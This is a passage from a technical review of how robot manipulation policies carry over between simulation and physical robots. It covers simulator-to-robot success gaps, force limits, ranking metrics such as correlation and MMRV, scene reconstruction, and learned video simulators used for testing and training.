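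*FetchMan* (2026) reports 73.3 per cent success for a physical humanoid that walks to an object and grasps it, also without real data. Replacing DINOv3, the network that processes its images, with SigLIP lowered success in simulation from 67 to 42 per cent. On the physical robot, the same change reduced success at walking and grasping together to zero, so the simulated scores understated the importance of the image network. The physical robot's success at the combined task also fell to zero when the policy output absolute target positions instead of changes from the current position.

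*Skill2Real* (2026) instead transfers knowledge as code. An agent built on a vision-language model writes and tests small programs in simulation, such as a routine for grasping, and keeps the ones that work. On a physical arm, it combines them into longer programs that take input from the real cameras. Access to the saved programs raised average completion on four tasks from 27.5 to 78.75 per cent. The simulator's physics has less influence on a program that moves the arm above an object and closes the gripper than on a network that learned every small movement from simulated contact.

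World action models are further behind. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained one on about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task and reports 35 per cent success on a physical arm, with ten trials per task. The model outperformed another type of policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but the two differ in design as well as training data.

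Success rates often fall more in the transfer for robot hands with several fingers, because these hands make many contacts at once. *UniBYD* (2025) reports more than 95 per cent success in simulation and an average of 62 per cent on the robot. Hong and Zhang's results show that the drop also depends on the policy, so simulation predicts real performance better for some policies than for others. Their own method grasped objects in 84 per cent of simulated trials and 77 per cent of physical ones. On a set of familiar objects, the earlier method ViViDex fell from 87 to 35 per cent, while another, AdaDexGrasp, fell only from 82 to 80.

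In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a four-fingered hand grip a block with some of its fingers and do a second job with the others. Their nine grasping policies succeeded in 94.7 per cent of simulated trials on average. On the real robot, they tested five complete two-stage tasks, with 15 trials each, but did not test the nine grasps separately.

| Second job, while holding the block | Second stage, simulation | Whole task, robot |
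|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Press a button | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Twist a knob | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9% | 40.0% |
| Pick up a second object | 76.5% | 26.7% |

The simulated success rates are measured from a successful grasp onward, so multiplying them by the average grasping rate gives a rough estimate for the whole task, about 66 per cent for pushing an object and 72 per cent for picking up a second one. The real robot's success rate was almost as high as the estimate for pushing, but about 46 points lower for picking up a second object. In 27 of the 41 failed trials, the robot completed the second job but did not keep hold of the block.

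Because of the reality gap, Foong and colleagues chose not to run the trained policies directly on the real robot, so these results do not measure how well the policies themselves transfer. Instead, the robot located the block once and chose the recording with the closest starting position from 50 successful simulated ones. It replayed that recording without further feedback, so the hand could not respond if the block began to slip. The results are closer to the worst case of the step-by-step bound than they would be for a policy that received feedback throughout.

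### Force and collision limits

Most of these experiments measure only whether the robot completed the task. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn that success can transfer to a real robot without the safety properties seen in simulation. The robot may still put an object in the right place but press too hard, or avoid collisions but leave too little room to recover from a mistake.

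Feedback helps a robot complete a task more than it helps it stay within safety limits. A robot can correct many errors and still reach the right final state, but a force limit applies at every moment, and a later correction doesn't repair a cracked glass. For example, an arm placing a cup on a table might resist being pushed off course like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre. If the table is 5 mm higher than in the simulator, the arm presses down with an extra 25 newtons, but the trial still counts as a success because the cup ends up on the table.

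The bound on success rates also applies to the chance of exceeding a limit, but it is too loose to be reassuring. If a policy exceeds a force limit in one simulated episode in a thousand, it could still exceed that limit in about a quarter of physical episodes under a bound of 26 percentage points.

In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation pulled a star-shaped peg out of a hole in all 20 physical trials, taking about two seconds each time. The peak force averaged 25.65 newtons, and the robot changed direction about 49 times per trial. Kim and colleagues describe another test, in which a trial fails if the force stays above 30 newtons for three steps in a row. The average peak force is not enough to determine whether any of the 20 trials would have failed that test.

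Collision limits can transfer from simulation to a real robot if both training and testing enforce them. Hong and Zhang penalised every contact with an obstacle during training and counted any collision as a failure. Their success rate was 66 per cent in simulation and 63 per cent on the robot. However, they detected real collisions with the arm's built-in detector, which may miss light touches that a simulator would register.

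Some developers add a safety margin or copy the robot's limits into the simulator. The AIREC researchers made the simulated wheelchair slightly larger than the real one, which stopped the robot from touching the chair. They also ended simulated episodes with a penalty of 1,000 points when the robot would have triggered its tipping alarm. *SPiDR* (2025) trains policies to respect safety limits even when the simulator is inaccurate. One test used a simulated race car and left relevant effects out of the training simulator. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the safety limit. It also transferred safely to a physical four-legged robot.

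A robot can also enforce a limit while it is running, which depends less on the training simulator. *ContactRL* (2025) adds a filter that changes the policy's commands when they could push the contact force above a safe level. When the robot handed small objects to people, the force stayed below 10 newtons, although friction, motor delay and contact differed somewhat from the simulation. The filter also suppressed small corrections near the target, so the robot positioned its hand slightly less accurately.

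## Taking real-world policies into simulation

A simulator can also be useful for a policy trained on physical robots. Researchers can continue training the policy in simulation and test it far more often than they could on a real robot. They can also copy a particular room into the simulator and generate training data for that room.

### Practising in an unfamiliar simulator

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model on 80 per cent of the physical block-pushing demonstrations, then moved both into the simulated version of the board. The policy succeeded in about 22 per cent of attempts there. A policy cloned from the same share of the data had succeeded in 62 to 63 per cent of attempts on the physical board, so the change of environment lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

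Practice in the simulator raised the success rate from 22 to about 59 per cent. This took roughly 2,500 attempts, equal to 3 per cent of the simulated block-to-block dataset. A policy cloned from 80 per cent of the simulated demonstrations does about as well, but its training data include some 68,000 block-to-block episodes recorded by people.

The reward model had learned to predict steps-to-go only from physical camera images, so its predictions had to remain useful on rendered ones. Joint pretraining on images and text again helped, and the policy improved much more slowly with the reward model that lacked it. It is less clear whether the learned success detector also worked in simulation. The researchers describe it as a substitute for an exact detector where none is available, such as on physical robots. A simulator can detect success exactly, so the simulated experiments may not have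 used the learned detector.

The researchers transferred the policy from reality to simulation because this made the experiment simpler, and they expect the result to be "strongly indicative" of transfer in the other direction. Transfer from simulation to reality usually involves no further training on the robot, so the comparable figure is the 22 per cent before practice, which is poor. The policy reached 59 per cent only after training in the environment where the researchers tested it. That improvement shows that the policy can adapt to a new environment and that the reward still works when the images change.

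The exact reverse would be a policy that learns from simulated demonstrations and then practises on a physical bench, guided by a reward model trained only on simulated images. The experiment makes this more plausible, and the amount of practice seems feasible, since the earlier physical runs added a similar share of episodes in about 20 hours. However, camera images usually vary more in lighting and shadow than rendered ones. A reward model trained on camera images has probably learned to ignore more variation, so going from simulation to reality could be harder. Block pushing also involves little of the complicated contact that simulators get wrong.

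Even after practice, the policy had not made up for starting in the wrong environment. Another policy, trained at first on only a tenth of the simulated demonstrations, reached 75 per cent with about a third as many practice episodes.

### Correlation and rank violation

A simulator used for testing doesn't have to reproduce a robot's success rate exactly. Someone choosing between two versions of a policy mainly needs to know which is better. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore judge a simulator by how well it preserves comparisons between policies. One of their measures is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

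r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √( Σ (R_i − R̄)² · Σ (S_i − S̄)² )

where R_i is policy i's success rate on the robot, S_i is its success rate in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The other measure, which they introduced, is the *mean maximum rank violation*:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j ( |R_i − R_j| × w_ij )

Here N is the number of policies, and w_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success between it and any policy the simulator misorders it with. It then averages these differences over all policies, so a lower score is better.

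The table applies both measures to three imaginary simulators. It includes the rank (Spearman) correlation, which uses only the order of the policies.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Policy B | 65% | 55% | 20% | 15% |
| Policy C | 20% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Correlation r | – | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
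| MMRV | – | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 |

Simulators X and Y each swap one pair of policies, so they have the same rank correlation. X swaps A and B, which differ by only five points on the robot, so a developer who trusted its ranking would give up at most five points. Y ranks C above B, although B scores 45 points higher on the robot. MMRV is therefore higher for Y than for X. Simulator Z gets the order right but greatly exaggerates A's lead, which lowers r but leaves MMRV at zero.

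Neither measure detects a constant bias. Adding 10 points to every score from simulator X would leave both numbers unchanged, so a simulator's scores can correlate very well with real-world results and still mislead readers about whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

### Making the simulator similar enough

Li and colleagues used these measures to develop SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two robots then common in research. They concentrated on how the arm moves and what the camera captures, rather than trying to copy the physical scenes exactly.

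To match the movement, they used system identification on existing demonstrations to adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. Before the adjustment, the simulated arm missed the can when it replayed a recording of a robot picking one up, but afterwards it succeeded. With two less accurate settings, the MMRV on this task rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and 0.10.

To make the simulated images match real ones, Li and colleagues pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, then projected textures from real photographs onto the objects. Partial matching could be worse than none. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.050 when the background, drawer and robot were all matched, and 0.142 when only the background and drawer were. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image confuse the policies.

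Across three groups of tasks on one robot, simulated results had an average correlation of 0.92 with physical results. Ranking the policies by their error on held-out demonstrations gave only 0.31, which is further evidence that the cloning loss is a poor predictor of success. The simulator also revealed a weakness that nobody had tested for, as changing the colour of the simulated arm affected a policy called Octo-Base much more than another policy. The researchers then wrapped the physical arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

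SIMPLER matched physical results less closely for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent vision-language-action models in three simulators and in 1,115 physical attempts. SIMPLER's average rank correlation with the physical results was 0.40 and its MMRV was 0.128, while the best simulator, REALM, had 0.70 and 0.030. Li and colleagues had designed SIMPLER around other robots and older policies, which may explain part of the drop. Each physical ranking also rests on five attempts per task and type of change, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the physical tests.

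REALM also reproduced the policies' weaknesses best. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered success most, followed by changes in layout, while changes to the image or the wording lowered it less. REALM showed the same overall pattern, but a third simulator, VLA-Arena, made layout changes look much more harmful than unfamiliar objects. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might have spent time on layout changes when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

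SIMPLER's pasted background is also limited because a flat photograph looks right only from a fixed viewpoint, and most current policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist as well. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, instead reconstruct the whole scene in three dimensions from a video of two to five minutes. They tested four policies in six scenes, with 20 physical and 50 simulated attempts per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and physical results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. A correlation based on four policies is imprecise, but six high values are unlikely to be due to luck. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent on the standard LIBERO benchmark, although their physical results ranged from poor to good.

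The reconstruction was not accurate enough by itself. To find out why, Jain and colleagues had policies control a physical robot while seeing simulated images, and concluded that visual mismatch was the main source of error. Missing shadows and slightly different lighting, which a person would hardly notice, changed what the policies did. The researchers therefore trained each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations, mixed with its original data. These demonstrations came from 15 other scenes and different tasks, so the policy could get used to rendered images without training on the test scenes or tasks.

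Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much of it made the policies overfit and the correlation fell again. Wang and colleagues also found that light fine-tuning raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. The policy therefore has to change slightly before the simulator can measure it properly. Jain and colleagues do not recommend their system as a full replacement for physical tests, partly because simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly.

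### The same policies on both sides

SIMPLER and PolaRiS mainly test policies that learned from physical data. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests whether a ranking from simulation also holds on the physical robot for policies that learned their tasks in simulation. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok built a simulated copy of a physical SO-101 setup, fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on simulated demonstrations, and ran them with the same weights in the simulator and on the physical arm. In a fifth system, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control code and one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, did the grasping.

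Each system attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality. To reproduce a simulated layout on the tabletop, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view and placed the real objects to match. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected if the simulated and physical results were unrelated, calculated from the two success rates.

| System | Simulation | Robot | Difference | Same outcome | Expected by chance |
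|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 76% | 60% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points | 64% | 51% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points | 56% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points | 64% | 51% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points | 91% | 68% |

The simulator ranked all five systems correctly, with a rank correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but it overestimated how well each one performed. In 57 of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, the system succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot.

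Simulation predicted outcomes on individual layouts much less reliably than it predicted the ranking. MolmoAct2 had the same outcome in simulation and reality in 91 per cent of cases, mostly because it failed nearly everywhere. For GR00T N1.7, agreement was only nine percentage points better than chance. A simulated success on a particular layout is therefore weak evidence that the real robot will succeed on it.

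The perfect ranking is also less certain than it looks. On the robot, π0.5 succeeded eight times and MolmoAct2 seven, so a change in the outcome of two trials could have reversed their order. Hickok's 95 per cent interval for the MMRV extends from 0 to 0.169. The gaps between policies also differed between simulation and the robot. GR00T N1.7 led MolmoAct2 by 31 points in simulation but only nine on the robot, while Galaxea 0.5's lead over GR00T N1.7 grew from 11 points in simulation to 29 on the robot.

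The simulated scores were too high partly for ordinary reasons. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily, and moving the bin by more than half an inch counted as failure. GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine physical ones. Many of the larger objects were also undersized in the simulator. An engineer can find and correct an error like the bin's weight, which might bring the scores closer.

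Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on physical ones. This fits the five systems, but it isn't a general rule, because the block-pushing policy trained on physical demonstrations did about 40 points worse in simulation.

### When success carries over but force does not

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tacinf*, built a simulator that also imitates touch sensors on the robot's fingertips. They trained eight versions of a policy on simulated data to pick up a drink carton, a can and a packet of cookies, either "firmly" or "gently". Success rates in simulation and on the physical robot had a correlation of 0.998 and an MMRV of 0.010.

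Two of the eight versions never succeeded, either in simulation or in reality. Including them raises the correlation, because any simulator in which a hopeless policy fails will match the real result. Without them, the correlation was still high, at 0.961.

The grip forces matched much less closely. For the four versions with the highest success rates, the average force under a "firm" instruction was 19 to 20 newtons in simulation and 9 to 16 on the robot. One version gripped the cookies with 24.5 newtons in simulation and 6.9 on the robot, yet succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts in both settings.

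On average, every version gripped harder when told to be firm than when told to be gentle, for all three objects, both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator could therefore show whether a policy follows the instruction, but it was less reliable for judging whether a grip is gentle enough. When told to grip the can gently, all four versions used 4.5 to 5.1 newtons in simulation and 6.4 to 8.3 on the robot. If the limit had been six newtons, all four would have passed in simulation but exceeded it on average on the robot. Part of the difference may be measurement error, since the physical sensors are not perfectly accurate.

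### Rebuilding a room from a phone scan

Researchers can also transfer a place instead of a policy. Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Splat2Act*, copy a user's rooms into a simulator, generate demonstrations there and return a policy adapted to those rooms. Zero-HLM, the humanoid project that also began with a smartphone scan, still needed people to steer the simulated robot. Splat2Act needs only the scan, one photograph of each object and the object's dimensions. It works as follows:

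1. A person walks through the rooms for 20 to 30 minutes with a phone that records colour and depth.
2. A program represents the rooms as a large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until an image drawn from them matches each recorded frame. This technique, *Gaussian splatting*, can then draw the rooms from viewpoints that the person never filmed.
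3. The blobs have no solid surface, so the program also extracts a mesh of connected triangles. The blobs supply the images, and the mesh tells the physics simulator where things collide.
4. An image-to-3D model turns each photograph into a solid object, which the program scales to the right dimensions.
5. The program searches the mesh for upward-facing surfaces, such as shelves and tables, and keeps those the robot can reach.
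6. It places objects on these surfaces, and a scripted controller picks them up. The controller uses the exact position of everything in the scene. If a grasp fails, the program restores the scene and tries another, and it saves only the successes.
7. Ye and colleagues fine-tune π0.5 on about 1,000 demonstrations with hundreds of public 3D objects, then on about 500 with the user's own objects.

The second stage teaches the policy to work from camera images instead of the exact positions the controller used. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 never succeeded, which is unsurprising because it had not been trained on data from the robot, a wheeled Stretch 3 with a telescoping arm.

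Ye and colleagues used 12 tasks in the scanned office for the physical test. They compared two policies that differed in whether the demonstrations for the first stage of fine-tuning came from the office alone or from 101 scanned scenes.

| First stage of fine-tuning | Simulation, 12 attempts | Robot, 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Office only | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| 101 scenes | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The simulated and physical scores differ by about three and eight points. This looks much better than the differences on the SO-101, but so few attempts cannot establish such close agreement. The usual approximate 95 per cent margin for a success rate p over n attempts is

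1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error is about 27 points for 66.7 per cent over 12 attempts, and about 16 for 63.9 per cent over 36 attempts. For the difference between the two rates it is about 31 points, so the results are compatible with a simulator that is 30 points too optimistic or nearly 30 points too pessimistic. The ranking of the two policies is no more certain, because they differ by only two successes in simulation and two on the robot.

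A simulation could match the real robot's average success rate even if its errors merely cancel out. The real arm extended less precisely than the simulated one, and its gripper more often closed in slightly the wrong place. But the real gripper bends on contact and its rubber fingertips hold better than the simulated ones, so a poor grasp could still succeed. For an object that needs a precise grasp and gains little from the rubber, these errors might not cancel, and the simulation could overestimate the success rate.

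The policy was also closely tied to the room. In simulation, the better policy succeeded in 62.5 per cent of a larger set of office tasks. When Ye and colleagues instead used data from a conference room in the second stage, with the same three target objects, success in the office fell to 15 per cent. In physical tests on two tables in a laboratory they had not scanned, the office policy picked up the objects in 33 and 22 per cent of attempts. A user who moved to another flat would probably need to scan it and train the policy again.

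### Why the direction of transfer matters

For a fixed policy, the performance gap between simulation and reality is the same in both directions, and so is the bound based on how often simulated and physical steps agree. The directions differ in how the policy was produced.

Write the simulator's optimism about a policy π as

e(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

where J is again the success rate. Let S be the policy that does best in simulation and R the one that does best on the robot. By definition, S does at least as well as R in simulation, and R does at least as well as S on the robot. It follows that

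e(S) − e(R) = [ J_sim(S) − J_sim(R) ] + [ J_real(R) − J_real(S) ] ≥ 0

because neither bracket can be negative. The simulator is therefore at least as optimistic about the policy optimised inside it as about the one optimised on the robot.

A simulator can accurately test a policy trained on a real robot even if policies trained in the simulator transfer badly. Suppose a robot can lift a mug in two ways. A firm grip works 70 per cent of the time in both simulation and reality. Flicking the mug up with one finger works 85 per cent of the time in simulation, where friction is too high, but 30 per cent of the time in reality. A policy trained in simulation would learn the flick, and its success rate would fall by 55 percentage points on the real robot. A policy trained on the real robot would learn the firm grip, which works equally often in simulation.

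Li and colleagues cite a physical example of this problem from earlier work on navigation, in which robots trained in simulation exploited the simulator's imperfections. A policy trained on physical data has had no opportunity to learn to exploit them. It can still score badly in simulation because the images are unfamiliar, as the block-pushing policy did, but brief training on simulated images can reduce that error.

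The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning. The four learned policies in SO-101 Bench copied demonstrations that people gave in simulation, so they had less opportunity to discover such tricks. Their optimistic scores are probably due more to the light bin, the shrunken objects and the familiar simulated images. But people steering a simulated arm also adapt to its physics, so their demonstrations can contain movements that work only in simulation.

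Ghasemipour and colleagues' policy had no experience of the simulator at first, but it then practised scoring well there over about 2,500 attempts. Its 59 per cent score in simulation does not show how well it would now do on the physical board. The practice might have improved its performance on the board or taught it habits that only work in simulation. The paper does not report another test on the board, which would have answered this.

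Ordinary development work can also reintroduce selection. If a team saves 20 versions of a policy trained on physical data and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, it is optimising for the simulator on a small scale. The chosen version is more likely than the others to have benefited from the simulator's errors or from luck. A few dozen physical attempts with the top candidates would give a fairer estimate of performance, provided the team didn't also use those attempts to choose between them.

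## Practising and testing inside learned video simulators

Building a physics simulator of a scene takes work for every object in it. Even Splat2Act, which scans a room with a phone, needs a photograph and the dimensions of each object. A video-generation model avoids most of this work. Researchers train it on robot recordings to generate the images a camera would record next, given the current image and a proposed movement. A policy can then attempt a task without a robot or a physics engine, responding to the generated images as if they came from its camera. In a video simulator, a separate policy chooses the movements and the video model only predicts the result, whereas a world action model such as DreamZero chooses the movements itself.

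### UniSim

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*, built an early general version called UniSim. It draws the next images from the distribution

p(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where o_t is the next short run of video frames, h_{t−1} the most recent frames and a_{t−1} the action. The action can be a motor command or a phrase such as "open the drawer". The generated frames become the history for the next action, and the cycle repeats.

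No single dataset had both varied scenes and detailed movement, so the researchers combined robot recordings, output from conventional simulators, videos of people doing chores, 3D scans of buildings and captioned photographs. They treated each photograph as a one-frame video. The model has 5.6 billion parameters, and training it took 20 days on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

A policy that started from PaLI then practised block pushing inside UniSim, using REINFORCE and a reward based on steps-to-go. Its success rate rose from 58 to 81 per cent over 48 tasks. On instructions to point at a block, which had few demonstrations, it rose from 12 to 71 per cent.

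Ghasemipour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that their approach works in video simulators. The evidence for success inside the simulator is good, but the evidence for success on the physical board is much weaker, because people judged success by watching videos that UniSim had generated. The policy may have improved partly by adapting to UniSim's errors. The researchers also ran the policy on the physical arm without further training and saw it complete tasks, but the 81 per cent figure does not come from those runs. The video model's training data included recordings from the same board, so neither the blocks nor the tasks were new to it.

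### Generated images and physics engines

A video simulator has only images, without the stored scene that a physics engine draws them from.

| | Physics engine | Video simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a scene | Shape, mass, friction and appearance of every object | One starting image per camera |
| Cloth, liquids and tools | Often need special models | Same procedure as for a block, if the training videos cover them well enough |
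| Available measurements | Positions, speeds, forces and exact success | Whatever a person or a model can judge from the images |
| Typical errors | Wrong friction or contact forces | Objects that change shape, vanish or appear |

Yang and colleagues point out that gripping a stationary cup with different forces can produce the same images, so a video simulator could not run the test of firm and gentle grips described earlier. Hidden objects can also disappear. If an apple was put in a drawer before the frames that UniSim takes as input, the drawer may be empty when it is reopened.

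Errors also grow differently in a learned video simulator than in a physics engine. A physics engine with the wrong friction moves a block the wrong distance but doesn't change the block itself. In generated video, a handle that is slightly blurred in one frame can become a different handle a few seconds later. DreamZero corrects such errors with real camera frames, but a video simulator has none to use because the attempt never takes place in the real world.

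*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift by feeding recorded movements from LIBERO into several video models and comparing the generated images with the recorded ones. The comparison used LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images. LPIPS rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512 for the paper's own model, and from 0.164 to 0.315 for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2. These scores only partly reflect a simulator's usefulness, because a blurred wall matters much less than a gripper drawn a centimetre out of place.

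Video simulators are also slower than physics engines. WoVR generates 23 frames per second, and the three models Jiang and colleagues compared it with generate between 1.35 and 7.

### Testing policies on generated video

Google DeepMind adapted its Veo 2 video model to predict the views of four cameras on a two-armed robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used the adapted model to test eight versions of a policy and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 physical attempts. On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

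They then tested unfamiliar scenes before building them. An image editor added an object to a photograph from the overhead camera, or changed the background, and a second version of Veo generated the matching views from the other cameras. The researchers later recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the policy they examined most closely, Veo correctly predicted that extra objects would reduce performance the least, a changed background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and physical success was 0.86 and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, but these figures are imprecise because the comparison covered so few conditions.

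The objects to be picked up, which included a toy jeep and a pink brush, were new to the policies, but the paper doesn't establish that they were absent from the video model's robot data. Predicting many of the failures also required little knowledge of the new object's physics. For example, when told to put the brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, so Veo only had to show an arm moving through the air. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly.

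Editing the scene also allows tests that would be dangerous with real people and objects. In one generated scene, a policy told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both failures with physical props. But each test lasted only eight seconds, and in one generated video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

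*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Its simulator starts from an open video model with 1.5 billion parameters and is trained on the 95,599 recordings in DROID, about 19,000 of which show failures. It generates one second of video at a time for three cameras, including one on the wrist. To limit drift, it uses seven earlier frames, each labelled with the arm's position. When the arm returns to a position, the model can use the earlier images from there.

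The researchers set up a robot in a new place with new camera positions, then ran three policies on seven kinds of task, both on the real robot and in Ctrl-World. The table shows their results averaged over the seven kinds of task. A policy "followed the instruction" if it attempted the right action on the right object, whether or not it succeeded.

| Policy | Followed instruction, robot | Followed instruction, Ctrl-World | Succeeded, robot | Succeeded, Ctrl-World |
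|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 42% | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 69% | 76% | 49% |

Ctrl-World ranked the policies in the same order as the physical robot on both measures, but it gave a lower success rate in all 21 combinations of policy and task. The largest gap was in closing a laptop, where π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of physical attempts and 5 per cent of simulated ones. It followed the instruction in 80 per cent of physical attempts and 70 per cent of simulated ones, so the simulator usually showed the arm going to the lid and then got the contact wrong. Guo and colleagues also found that policies often try again after a failed grasp on the physical robot, and that the simulator sometimes fails to reproduce these retries. The scene was new to the video model, but they do not claim that the kinds of task were also new to it.

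### Practising on generated video

Guo and colleagues next used Ctrl-World to improve π0.5. They generated 400 attempts per task, had people pick out 25 to 50 successful ones, and fine-tuned the policy on those. The average success rate on the physical robot rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

The policy tended to repeat the same behaviour from the same starting image, so the researchers varied the arm's starting position or reworded the instruction. For instance, if "place glove in box" failed, calling the glove "the cloth" might work. They could then pair the successful movements with the original instruction. This works well for teaching a policy what words refer to, which is what most of the tasks tested, such as picking up the object at the top right or the larger of two blocks.

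Success on two objects described as unseen, a glove and a stapler, rose from 25 to 75 per cent. Guo and colleagues do not say whether DROID's videos contained gloves or staplers. Either way, the gain is in semantic generalisation, because the robot could already pick things up. They do not expect their simulator to be accurate enough to improve how the robot physically carries out instructions that the policy already interprets correctly.

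*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also reports gains in execution. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four physical tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. Success rose from 22 to 68 per cent on the laptop task and from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent on the cup task. The policy had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so these results are better evidence that the method can refine a skill than that it can teach a new one.

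### Turning generated videos into demonstrations

The clearest test of new motions comes from NVIDIA. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, skip practice and use a video model to produce demonstrations that nobody recorded:

1. They fine-tune an existing video model, usually Wan2.1, on recordings of the robot, so that it learns how the robot's body looks and moves.
2. They give it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
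3. A second network estimates the motor commands from pairs of frames. It learns this inverse dynamics from the same robot recordings.
4. They train a policy on the generated videos and estimated commands by ordinary imitation.

In the main experiment, the video model's robot data consisted of 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down. The researchers then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as opening a microwave, ironing and vacuuming. The robot data included none of these behaviours, although the model's original training on web video had probably included people doing similar things.

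Average success on the 14 behaviours was 43.2 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for a policy trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. Both figures include partial credit. Success at watering flowers rose from 50 to 95 per cent, but tasks that began at zero are more convincing evidence of behavioural generalisation. Among these, success rose to 90 per cent for hitting a keyboard, 55 per cent for using the vacuum cleaner and 45 per cent for opening a laptop. Lighting a candle improved only from 10 to 15 per cent. In rooms where nobody had recorded the robot, average success over 13 tasks, some of them new behaviours, rose from zero to 28.5 per cent.

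These success rates are modest, but a robot must succeed occasionally to learn from practice, and DreamGen makes that possible for some motions that were missing from the robot data. It also takes a lot of computation. Generating 240,000 videos for a simulated benchmark took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 minutes of GPU time per video.

Jang and colleagues also measured how well video models handle new motions. They fine-tuned four models on 100 recordings of the humanoid and had each generate videos with new objects or new behaviours. People judged whether the robot in the video followed the instruction, and automatic graders scored how physically plausible the video was.

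| Video model | Followed instruction, new objects | Followed instruction, new behaviours | Physics score, new objects | Physics score, new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 52.0% | 14.9% | 39.0 | 12.8 |
| CogVideoX | 72.0% | 21.3% | 55.0 | 24.7 |
| Wan2.1 | 80.0% | 74.5% | 69.0 | 64.9 |
| Cosmos | 84.0% | 68.1% | 73.0 | 64.9 |

All four models did worse with new behaviours than with new objects, but the drop was much smaller for the two best. Newer video models may do better still. The graders sometimes misjudge the physics themselves, and a plausible video can still be wrong about a particular contact. If the generated gripper passes just beside a microwave's handle and the door opens anyway, a robot trained on the estimated commands will learn to miss the handle.

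### Successes that would have been failures

Such a video is especially harmful when a robot is practising with a reward. A robot attempting an unfamiliar task makes contacts that are missing from the video model's training data, so the model generates the result from similar-looking scenes. If most of those scenes show successes, it will tend to generate a success. A reward model may then score the attempt as successful, and even a perfect judge of images would, because the images do show a success. In the earlier drawer experiment, someone watching the video could see that the robot had opened the wrong drawer. Here the video itself is wrong, and the error appears only when a real robot repeats the movements.

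*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Ctrl-World, counted these false successes. The team took 50 recorded clips of a robot handling an object, replayed the same movements in the video model and checked whether the outcome matched.

| Data used to fine-tune Ctrl-World | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
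| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

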